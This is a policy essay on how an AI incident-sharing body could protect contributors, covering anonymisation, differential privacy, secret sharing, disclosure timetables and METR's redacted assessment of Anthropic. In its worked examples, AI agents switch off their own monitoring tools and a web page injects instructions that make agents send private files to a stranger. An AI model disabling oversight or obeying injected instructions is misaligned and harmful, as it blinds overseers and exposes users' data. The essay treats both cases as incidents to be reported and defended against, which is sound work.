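Collecting less is the best defence against a breach, because it still works when other defences have failed. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it couldn't rule out that they had seen the files. The law that let CISA require plants to submit this information had expired six months earlier, but CISA was still storing it.

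Deleting identity records early reduces the number an intruder can find. If the body receives 50 reports a month and destroys identity records after one month, an intruder will find about 50. If it keeps them for five years, the intruder will find 3,000.

The body should also refuse some material. FLARE-AI refuses child sexual abuse images, which are illegal to possess, and directs people to the appropriate authorities. The body should refuse model weights and customers' files, and it should accept working attack code only if its staff can't check the flaw without it. The FAA lets airlines and other organisations transfer reports to NASA directly from their internal reporting systems. This is convenient, but an AI developer that connected its incident tracker to the body in the same way could easily send much more than the body needs.

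### Labels for passing information on

People who receive a warning from the body need to know whom they may show it to. Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) for this, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. US agencies also use it, according to the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024). The definitions below come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

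| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use for the 3 March report |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients | A call to the logging program's maker about the exact weakness |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A detailed warning to other developers' security teams |
| AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A warning to a cloud company whose customers run similar agents |
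| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | General advice to everyone who reports to the body |
| CLEAR | Anyone | A published lesson |

The source chooses the label and may add further restrictions. A recipient who wants to share the information more widely has to ask the source for permission.

The labels are quick to learn but offer limited protection. HSToday notes that the protocol, unlike formal classification, isn't legally binding. The protocol also contains no rules on encryption and isn't meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. The body should therefore write the labels into its contracts with recipients and attach penalties for breaking them.

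The body should also define the community for GREEN. If nobody defines it, FIRST treats the community as everyone who works in cybersecurity or defence, which is far too many people for a warning about an unfixed flaw. AMBER could let a warning reach a rival that is a client of the recipient, so AMBER+STRICT would be a safer default.

### Why it is hard to disguise six developers

A label doesn't stop an authorised recipient from guessing whose report it was. In the 1990s the agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees released medical records of about 135,000 employees and family members that it believed were anonymous. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, describes buying the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and using it to find the state governor's medical records. Six people on the list had the governor's birth date, three of them were men, and only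 one of those men lived in his postal district.

Someone trying to work out which frontier developer a report describes starts with only about six candidates. Suppose that four of the six have agents that can control a computer, two of those four released a model in February, and only one of the two rents computers in the region where the event happened. A report that included those three harmless-looking details would identify the company. Three yes-or-no facts are usually enough if each rules out half of the remaining candidates.

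Sweeney proposed a test called k-anonymity. A data release passes if every combination of details that outsiders could look up elsewhere fits at least k people in the release. If k is 3, for example, nobody can use those details to narrow a record down to fewer than three people. The publisher can meet the test by leaving details out or making them vaguer, such as by giving a birth year instead of a full date.

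For AI reports, the body should count developers instead of records. Sweeney assumed that each record was about a different person, but three similar reports could all come from one developer, which would then have no protection. The most interested readers are the developers themselves, and each knows whether it was responsible. If a warning fits only two companies, the innocent one can therefore identify the other. The body should aim for warnings that fit at least three developers, and preferably more.

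Even then, the test doesn't hide what the candidates have in common. One of Sweeney's example tables meets the standard for k = 2, but the two Black women in it who were born in 1965 both have hypertension. Anyone who knew that one of these women was in the table would learn that she had hypertension. Similarly, if all three developers that fit a warning had disabled the same safeguard, anyone who knew that a developer was one of the three would learn that it had disabled the safeguard, without needing to know which of them wrote the report.

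Written accounts are even harder to disguise than tables, and AI has made it cheap to identify who wrote them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to their real identities, and removed the identifying details from summaries of their posts. An AI agent with web access correctly named 226 of them and gave the wrong name for 25, for $1 to $4 each. People who link to their real names are probably easier to identify than most. But the agent also appears to have identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had released in partly redacted form, although the researchers couldn't fully verify these matches.

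The body could use the same technique to test its own warnings. Before sending one, it would give the text to an agent and ask which developer the warning was about. The agent should run on the body's computers and search a saved copy of public web pages, so that its searches don't leak information. If the agent picks the right developer more often than chance, the staff should make the text vaguer, combine the case with similar ones, or wait until more developers fit the description. Other developers remain exposed while the staff wait.

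### Hiding one company in a total

Publishing only totals can still reveal individual developers' counts. Suppose the body announces that six developers had 40 near misses between them in a year. Five of them could add up their own counts and subtract the sum from 40 to learn the sixth's. If the total were 0, everyone would know that each developer's count was 0.

Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise. It requires that changing one contributor's data has little effect on the chance of any published result. In symbols, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one contributor's data, and any set of results S,

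Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here M is the procedure that produces the published figure, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter, with smaller values giving more privacy. If ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one possible count for a developer as under another. If a rival thought a developer was equally likely to have had 0 or 20 near misses, seeing the published total could make it at most 73% sure of either number.

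A common method is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. The distribution's scale is the most that one contributor can change the total, divided by ε. This is also the average size of the noise. If each of the six developers can have up to 20 near misses and ε is 1, the scale is 20 / 1 = 20.

This noise can be larger than a true total of 40. The published figure has a 37% chance of being off by more than 20, and the range that covers 95% of cases runs from about −20 to 100. Setting ε to 5 would shrink that range to about 28 to 52, but the privacy guarantee would be weak, because a result could then be 148 times as likely under one count as under another.

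The body could instead add only enough noise to hide any single near miss. One near miss changes the total by 1, so the scale of the noise falls to 1 and the published figure would usually be within 3 of the truth. But this noise wouldn't hide whether a developer had 2 near misses or 15, which is probably what the developer cares about most. A contributor should therefore always ask exactly what the noise is meant to hide. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from NIST, covers how to judge such promises.

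Differential privacy works much better with large numbers. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) covers about 760,000 private-sector employees and uses an ε of 1.1875. Each published count has a 95% chance of being within 45 people of the true count, which hardly matters in a workforce that large. The state says the noise protects organisations as well as individuals. However, the 1,526 forms covered about 500 employees each on average, so an error of 45 hides a person much better than it hides an employer.

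Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee. If the body publishes a figure every quarter with an ε of 1, its guarantee for the year is only as good as an ε of 4. For six developers, one total every year or two would therefore be more useful than a detailed quarterly table.

### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Noise protects a published total, but somebody still has to calculate it. Secure computation lets several parties do this without revealing their numbers to one another or to the body.

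The simplest version is secret sharing. Suppose developers A, B and C have had 7, 12 and 4 near misses like the one on 3 March. They use arithmetic modulo 100, which here means keeping only the last two digits of a sum. Each developer splits its count into three numbers, called shares. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count. A picks 31 and 58, then needs 18, because 31 + 58 + 18 = 107, which becomes 7. Each developer sends one share to each of three computers, each run by a different organisation.

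| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 31 | 58 | 18 | 7 |
| Developer B | 45 | 20 | 47 | 12 |
| Developer C | 90 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| Column sum modulo 100 | 66 | 81 | 76 | 23 |

Each computer adds up its column and publishes only the result. The three results add up to 223, which is 23 modulo 100, so the developers learn that they had 23 near misses in total. The operator of computer 1 can't infer anything about A's count from the number 31, because A's other two shares could add up to anything. Even if the operators of computers 1 and 2 compared A's shares, every count from 0 to 99 would still be possible. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, because with a modulus of 100, 123 near misses would also show up as 23.

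A and B can still cheat by pooling their counts. They had 19 near misses between them, so they subtract 19 from 23 and learn that C had 4. Better encryption can't prevent this, because A and B need only the total and their own counts. With six developers, five would have to collude to learn the sixth's count, but any four could learn the combined count of the other two. Adding noise to the total would make the subtraction less reliable, but it would also make the figure less accurate for everyone.

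Persuading organisations to take part and getting usable data from them has been harder than computing results quickly, which is rarely a problem. *SEPIA* (2009) describes a system that could combine network security data from 140 contributors in close to real time, using nine ordinary computers to do the calculation.

### What happened in Boston

The best-known long-running use of secure computation is a study of pay in Greater Boston. The city wanted to measure pay gaps by gender and race, and many employers promised to help. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effort stalled because the employers feared legal and commercial trouble if they shared payroll data. The organisers looked for a neutral third party to hold the data, but the candidates also feared being sued. An AI information body could face the same problem, since holding secrets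 brings legal risk.

Boston University offered a way to do the study without anyone holding the data. Each employer adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*. It sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party adds up the random numbers and gives the university only the sum. The university subtracts that sum from the sum of the disguised totals to get the true total, without learning any employer's figures.

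Getting the system running took two years. Much of that time was spent explaining it to employers and making it work with software they already had, so they needed only a web browser and an Excel spreadsheet. Each session typically lasts two weeks, during which employers can correct and resubmit their figures. The organisers have to choose all their questions in advance, because a new one requires new code.

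The study has run every two years since 2016. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations and found that women earned 88 cents for every dollar men did. An earlier round covered 156,000 employees, according to Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*, so coverage can shrink even when a system is trusted.

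The system still depends on its organisers being honest. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that the university and the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which runs the study, could in theory uncover an employer's data by combining what they hold. Both rely on their reputations and would be legally liable if they colluded. An AI body could make collusion harder by giving the roles to organisations in different countries, or by splitting the data among more organisations.

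Massachusetts has since extended the method to the whole state, and the experience shows how messy data can undermine it. Employers sent in copies of federal forms, some handwritten or illegible. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts received 2,294 private-sector submissions in 2026 and extracted data from 1,962. Before the secure computation, researchers used software to read the forms on computers that had never been online, in a room with controlled access, and corrected large errors by hand. The original forms therefore depended on locked rooms and offline computers for protection, just as they would have without the cryptography.

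### Seven companies with fifty incidents

A closer precedent for AI is SCRAM, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* describes how seven large companies used it in 2020 to combine data on 50 security incidents. They encrypted their data in a way that let the researchers calculate with it but not read it. All seven then had to use their own keys to unlock the result.

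The researchers compared the incidents with a list of nearly 200 standard security measures to find which missing or failed measures had cost the most. Failures to stop malicious software, attacks through unauthorised network ports and poor handling of logs had each led to total losses of more than $1 million. Every company had said it blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through them accounted for many of the largest losses. The calculation couldn't show whether the companies were mistaken about their defences or attackers had found a way past them.

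*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) describes SCRAM as a fairly simple prototype that could only count and add, and that needed people to enter data by hand on isolated computers. One company entered its data in the wrong format, which affected the analysis. Mistakes like this are hard to spot when nobody can see the inputs.

The most serious problem for a small group of developers is that the combined results can reveal sensitive facts about individual companies even when the encryption works. Magrefty demonstrated this in *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 thesis. Existing privacy methods were inadequate for such a small dataset, so Magrefty proposed two others. One replaces each number with a set of yes-or-no questions and randomly changes some of the answers. The other groups similar values and publishes only a summary of each group. Both reduce accuracy. With six developers, a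 group in the second method may also contain only one, so its summary would describe that developer alone.

The SCRAM team hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, which would have helped with this problem. An AI body can't recruit 80 frontier developers, but it could include the much larger number of companies that run AI agents built by others. Many of their near misses would involve the same weaknesses.

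### Proving one fact without handing over the rest

The information somebody needs often comes attached to information they don't need. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call this the bundling problem and give the example of a driving licence. A customer who shows a licence to prove their age in a bar also reveals their height and exact date of birth. They can't show only the date of birth, because the barman needs the rest of the card to know that it is genuine. An AI developer has the same difficulty when the logs that would prove its agents stayed within a limit also contain customers' prompts.

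A neutral body can look at the whole bundle and confirm the one fact. But the body then knows more than anyone else, so someone has to make sure it doesn't misuse that knowledge. Three methods would let it see less.

The first is secure hardware. Some chips can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave, whose memory even the computer's owner can't normally read. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program that is running. A developer could load its model into the enclave while a government tester loaded secret test questions, and each would receive only the score. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, so it showed that the software could work but not that a developer would trust it with a frontier model.

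In October 2025 academic researchers showed that they could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment if they had physical access to the computer. The tester therefore has to worry about the secrecy of its questions if the developer owns the computer, and the developer has to worry about its model if the tester does. They could keep the computer in a guarded building that belongs to neither of them.

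A zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, relies on mathematics instead of a special chip. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer that has already sent the body a fingerprint of its logs could later prove that the matching logs contain fewer than five cases in which an agent switched off a recorder, without showing the logs or the exact number. Simple proofs are quick, but proofs about large AI models take a lot of computation. A 2024 system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, had run correctly on one input.

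Remote queries let the body analyse a developer's logs without receiving them. The body sends a small program to the developer, which inspects it, runs it on the logs and returns an approved answer. Bluemke and colleagues describe a project of this kind under the Christchurch Call, an initiative against extremist content online. Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand planned to let outside researchers examine the companies' recommendation algorithms with OpenMined's software. But several answers that are harmless separately can together reveal a secret. If a researcher asks for the number of incidents, and then for the number that did not involve a certain customer, the difference reveals how many involved that customer.

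| Method | What others learn | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | An approximate total | Accuracy, especially with few contributors | The body has set the noise to hide what contributors care about |
| Secret sharing | An exact total, and whatever people can infer from it | Setting it up and persuading people to join | The organisations running the computers don't all collude |
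| Secure hardware | The agreed result | Special chips and protection of the building | The chip works as promised and nobody tampers with it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a statement is true | Heavy computing for complicated statements | The cryptography is sound and the original logs were honest |
| Remote queries | Each approved answer | Staff time to check every question and answer | The owner runs the query on the real data |

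The methods work best together. For instance, the body could use secret sharing to calculate a total, then add noise to the total before anyone sees it.

None of these methods shows that the information is true. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), which describes a simple form of secret sharing, explicitly assumes that nobody supplies incorrect data, although some participants may work together to learn another's secrets. If a developer enters 2 instead of 12, the calculation will be secure but the total will be wrong. A zero-knowledge proof can't make up for incomplete logs either, so the body would still need outside evidence and audits.

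The methods also work much better for numbers than for accounts of what happened. Six developers could use secure computation to learn that their agents had switched off a recorder 23 times, but not that the cause was a folder with the wrong permissions. The analyst learned that only by calling the engineer back.

A sensible body would therefore start with the count. It could ask every developer how often its agents had interfered with a monitoring tool, and use secret sharing to calculate the total. If the total were close to zero, no developer would have to write a detailed account. If it were high, the body would invite each developer to send one, and they would all know by then that the problem was fairly common. A developer should feel less at risk admitting to one of 23 such events than to what might be the only one.

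## What is published and what stays confidential

Once its analysts understand a report, the body has to decide whom to tell. Three groups have a claim to know something.

People exposed to a live danger need instructions quickly. If a hospital's scheduling agent will leak patients' files whenever it reads a certain web page, the hospital needs to know right away that it should cut off the agent's access to those files. The hospital can do that without knowing how the page works or which developer reported the problem.

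Other developers and researchers can usually wait a few days, but they need an explanation of what failed and a way to test their own systems for the same weakness.

The public, including legislators and journalists, has to judge both the AI companies and the body. To do that, it needs to know totals, trends, and how often the body agreed to keep something confidential, but it has little use for the details of an attack.

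A single announcement can't serve everyone. If the body waits for a full explanation, a hospital may leak files in the meantime. If it publishes the explanation on the first day, attackers will get it too.

### Confidential reports and public lessons

In CircleID, Accascina proposes keeping "reports confidential, lessons public, with exceptions narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited" by default. NASA already handles pilots' reports this way. Accascina argues for publishing lessons beyond the membership because people build AI wherever they have a model and a computer. If only members learn a lesson, everyone else keeps making the mistake, and members eventually suffer too.

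Suppose the body wants to publish its advice about agents that switch off their own monitoring tools, and a developer objects that this would show attackers how to disable its monitoring. Under a narrow exception, the body would withhold the name of the vulnerable setting but still publish the advice to move such settings out of agents' reach. The staff would record what they withheld, who asked and what harm they expected. Someone who took no part in the decision could read the withheld passage and overrule the decision. The exception would lapse after, say, 90 days unless the developer showed the danger remained. If the developer's real objection is that customers would lose confidence in its product, the body should publish.

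Accascina would let the company correct errors and point out concrete risks, but not decide alone. The body's staff aren't ideal judges either, because they depend on the company's goodwill for its next report. A small outside panel with five working days to rule would be better. It might include a security specialist, a retired judge and someone who has represented injured consumers. The panel could hear from intelligence agencies, but an exception that a government requested should expire like any other. The staff should send urgent warnings without asking the panel, because a day's delay could do more damage than a badly worded warning.

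### One flaw in four developers' models

Suppose a developer reports a web page that makes its AI agent send private files to a stranger, and the body's staff find that the page has the same effect on models from three other developers. A reasonable timetable might look like this.

| Day | Who hears | What they get | What the body holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Security teams at the four developers | The page, and steps for reproducing the fault | Who reported it |
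| 3 | Organisations that run the affected agents, through the developers | Advice to keep agents away from outside pages while they can open private files | How the page works |
| 7 | Other members | A description of the weakness and a filter for known versions | The page |
| 30 | The public | The existence of the flaw, the rough scale of any harm and what users should do | Details that would help someone rebuild the page |
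| 30 days after the fix, or day 120 at the latest | The public | The cause, which defences worked and which failed | The working page, any tool for making new versions of it, and the list of organisations still exposed |

The body should never publish the items in the last cell. They would help attackers much more than defenders, who can protect themselves with the filter and the explanation.

The other members don't get the page because every extra copy makes a leak more likely. If each organisation that holds it has a 1% chance of leaking it before the fix, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is 4% with four developers and 70% with 120 members. But if criminals are already using the page, keeping it secret protects much less, and the body should warn the public on day 0.

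Deadlines can work well for ordinary software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes, and by 2019 makers had fixed about 96% of the flaws it reported within the deadline. AI models are harder to fix. A developer can train a model to ignore the instructions on one malicious page and find that it still follows a reworded version, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A company could therefore say for years that its fix wasn't finished, so the timetable needs a final date.

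A developer might also not reply. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, allows OpenAI in certain circumstances to alert CISA, similar agencies or the public without the consent of the software's maker. An information body should reserve the same right.

The draft timetable for SAFE, the exchange that the Linux Foundation proposed in August, is simpler. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security limits. If these deadlines had run from Monday 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in, its report to the exchange would have been due on 24 July and its public report on 19 August. OpenAI told both Hugging Face and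 the public sooner than the draft would have required, but the draft would have added a confidential report that other developers could learn from.

Four business days is slow for a flaw that several developers share. A company that finds the web page on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday to tell the exchange, and the other three developers would not learn of it until then. Someone independent should also decide when the security limit on publication applies, or members will decide it for their own cases.

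The Linux Foundation says SAFE could publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings. Other developers need these, but someone could also learn how to build the web page from a test for it. The body could keep such a test on its own server, let developers send their agents there and tell the developers only whether their agents passed.

FLARE-AI solves a different problem by letting a researcher send one report to many recipients. Zhu and colleagues estimate that an outside researcher who finds a flaw in many models could otherwise spend a day or more filling in forms for a dozen organisations. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the report's contents, and the researcher chooses among them. When it launched in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

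*FLARE-AI* surveys 12 existing systems for receiving reports, of which eight coordinate with other organisations, nine allow public disclosure and only three let people report anonymously. Sending all of them the same report on the same day would be convenient but risky, because some are databases that exist to publish what they receive. A researcher could instead use FLARE-AI to reach the affected developers and the information body on day 0, and send the report to public databases after the fix.

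### What METR saw and what readers saw

A recent case shows how hard it is to publish convincing conclusions from secret evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

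METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

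Although Bot Mutiny is based on confidential data, it includes enough figures for a sceptic to argue against METR's conclusion, which is a good sign. It reports that the main benchmark trend since October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

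Readers of METR's report had to take the reasoning behind some of its most important conclusions on trust. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress will keep accelerating. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another honest team might have read it differently. Mowshowitz infers that METR's full case is stronger than its public one, and accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all. That may be right, but outsiders can't check how strong the redacted case is. Anthropic's motives don't settle the question either, because fast progress alarms regulators but also attracts investors.

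METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Not every agreement allows this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review. Anthropic removed nothing, but readers never hear about vetoed reviews, so a clean published review is weaker evidence than it looks.

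Reports on AI companies can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it noted. The November assessment relied more on details of how Anthropic trains its models, and Anthropic had already said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that computing and training information was too commercially sensitive to publish.

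A report with no visible gaps can also mislead readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said a higher factor was plausible. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone therefore has to compare the conclusions of the two versions as well as the blacked-out passages.

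### A reason for each redaction, and a second reader

Anthropic gave one reason for all the redactions: the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a reasonable concern, because a rival could use training data of this kind, and faster rivals might increase the danger to everyone as well as end Anthropic's lead. But nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it applies to every redacted passage.

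In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a US federal appeals court held that an agency withholding documents in a freedom-of-information case must itemise them and justify each decision. A similar entry for the METR assessment might read: "Two sentences on training efficiency. Would help rivals. Bears on whether acceleration will continue. Expires November 2027." Readers would then know which conclusions rest on hidden evidence and when they can check them. METR already does part of this with its table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The expiry dates could be fairly early, since a training secret loses value quickly when a company makes two years' progress in one.

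A British parliamentary committee asked for something similar on 27 November. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wanted either the full report or an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White repeated the general reason and accepted that secrecy "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

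METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid, which limits how much itemised reasons can explain. A second reviewer could read the unredacted text and tell the public whether the conclusions follow, whether each redaction fits its stated reason and whether the public version misleads. METR has done part of this job for Anthropic's documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, and in March 2026 METR commented on the redactions in another Anthropic report. METR wrote the November text itself, and no outside reviewer appears to have checked it in the same way.

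A second reviewer would reduce the risk of error but not remove it. If each team had a 20% chance of misreading the evidence and their mistakes were independent, both would misread it only 4% of the time. But their mistakes wouldn't be fully independent, because both teams would depend on what Anthropic chose to show them. Brinsa notes that the company could decline METR's individual requests.

The committee has a democratic mandate, but Anthropic has some reason to hesitate. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. Both sides could agree on a technical reviewer, who would read the report at Anthropic's office and give the committee only conclusions. That might satisfy Byrne without the risk that the committee publishes the report.

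### How much secrecy is justified

Victims have the best claim to more openness. Somebody who wants to know why an AI agent deleted their medical records can't find out from a lesson published without names. Secrecy can also create more victims. In the 1990s, confidential settlements over failing Firestone tyres kept evidence from other drivers. The company recalled millions of tyres in 2000, and American regulators eventually linked the tyres to more than 200 deaths.

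Scientists need evidence they can reanalyse, because an estimate can change a lot with the choice of method, as the METR figures show. They also need permission to investigate AI systems themselves. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that developers' terms of service can deter researchers from looking for flaws, and asks developers to promise not to take action against those who act in good faith.

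Legislators can't write sensible rules about events they don't know about. In a September letter, the chair of the Commons science committee had to ask the AI minister what reporting requirements covered incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). If only the developers know how often their agents escape, they have a large advantage in any argument about regulation.

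The first reason for secrecy is that publication is irreversible. A body that withholds a jailbreak for too long can still publish it later, but it can't take back a published method for making a pathogen. It also has to consider how contributors will behave once they expect publicity.

Heart surgery offers some evidence on the effects of publishing performance figures. New York State began publishing death rates after bypass operations around 1990, and the newspaper *Newsday* went to court to get the figures for individual surgeons. Between 1989 and 1992 the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41%. Supporters credited publication, although deaths also fell in Massachusetts, which published no such figures. In 2003 the economist David Dranove and colleagues found that published ratings in New York and Pennsylvania had led surgeons and hospitals to favour healthier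 patients, and that sicker patients did worse. If the body published each developer's incident count, AI developers could improve their figures even more easily, by running fewer difficult tests.

The case for publishing is strongest for lessons, totals and the body's own decisions, while working attacks and contributors' identities have the strongest case for secrecy. Victims should hear directly what happened to them, whatever the body publishes. The hardest material is in between, such as the training data in the METR case, where a delay protects a legitimate secret but also postpones scrutiny. Brinsa warns that if a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen before the public learns of the advance. A confidential second reviewer should therefore see all such material immediately, and the public should see it when the confidentiality exception expires.

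### How the body answers for its own decisions

The body will often ask people to trust decisions they can't examine, so it should publish everything it can about how it makes them. Each year it could publish how many reports it received, how many warnings it sent and how long the warnings took. It should also publish how many requests it received to withhold a lesson, how many it received from governments to see its files, and how many of each it refused. It shouldn't break these figures down by company, because there are so few frontier developers.

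Refusal counts can understate how closely a panel scrutinises requests. From 1979 to 2012 the US court that authorises foreign-intelligence surveillance received nearly 34,000 applications and rejected about a dozen. Critics called it a rubber stamp, while its defenders answered that judges had often made the government change or withdraw weak applications. The body should therefore also report how many requests its panel narrowed. If companies ask for 40 exceptions, and the panel grants 10, narrows 20 and refuses 10, readers can see that it is scrutinising them.

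Publication deadlines help only if missing one has a consequence. A lesson should go out automatically on its final date, without any disputed passage, unless the panel has approved a delay. The body should list every late lesson by case number and give a one-line reason.

An inspector should be able to open any file, question any employee and arrive without warning. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security has similar powers over the country's spy agencies, and reports publicly on what it finds. The legislature could appoint the AI body's inspector for a single fixed term, so that nobody there could influence a reappointment. The inspector would read a random sample of decisions and publish the number that broke the rules. If a sample of 60 contained no violations, the true rate would probably be below 5%.

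This goes further than an audit of access records, because the inspector would read the reports themselves. Contributors may reasonably object to another person reading their reports, so the inspector should read files only on the body's premises, face the same penalties for a leak as its staff and have no right to pass reports to a regulator. If the body destroys identity records after a month, the inspector would have to visit at least monthly to check them.

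People also need a way to appeal. Contributors may think a planned lesson would identify them, while victims or researchers may think the body has withheld too much. People asking for more can't see the missing passage, so an appeal panel has to read it for them. The US government has had a similar panel for classified documents since the 1990s, and that panel has ordered at least partial release of most of the documents it has ruled on. A contributor's appeal could delay the publication of a lesson for a few days, but it should never delay a warning about a current danger.

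Finally, the body should report its own security failures. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models in March and spent its credits. In May, the attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR and its security consultants concluded that the attackers had reached no sensitive information, but METR still published both incidents as near misses. The disclosure came five months after the theft. If the body gives its contributors 30 days to publish a preliminary account, it should meet the same deadline.

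## How trust grows or is lost in operation

Contributors decide whether to trust an information body each time they have something to report. Good rules may persuade them to send a first report, but whether they keep reporting depends more on what they got back for earlier reports.

### Why members keep contributing

A simple model of this is a repeated exchange. In each round, which could be a quarter or a year, contributing costs a member c, and it gains b from what the others contribute. A member that has something to report but stays silent saves c and still gains b in that round. If the others notice, they stop sharing with it for good, so it gains nothing in later rounds. As in the earlier example of the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, δ is the value of a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now.

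A member that always contributes earns b − c every round, which is worth (b − c) / (1 − δ) in total. If the others always notice silence, a silent member earns b once. Contributing therefore pays when

(b − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ b, or δ ≥ c / b.

With c = 1 and b = 4, δ has to be at least 0.25, so even an impatient member will contribute.

Now let q be the chance per round that the others notice a persistently silent member. That member earns b in the first round and has a chance of 1 − q of doing so again in the next, so silence is worth b / (1 − δ(1 − q)). Contributing pays when

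(b − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ b / (1 − δ(1 − q)), or δ ≥ c / (c + q(b − c)).

If q is 10%, the threshold is 1 / 1.3, or about 0.77. The table, which sets c to 1, shows how the threshold changes with detection and with the value of what members get back.

| Chance of noticing silence each round | Lowest δ if b = 4 | Lowest δ if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
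| 1% | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The weight δ also includes the chance that the exchange will still exist, so even a large company may fall short of 0.77. A company that values next year's dollar at 95 cents, and thinks the exchange has an 80% chance of surviving the year, has a δ of 0.76.

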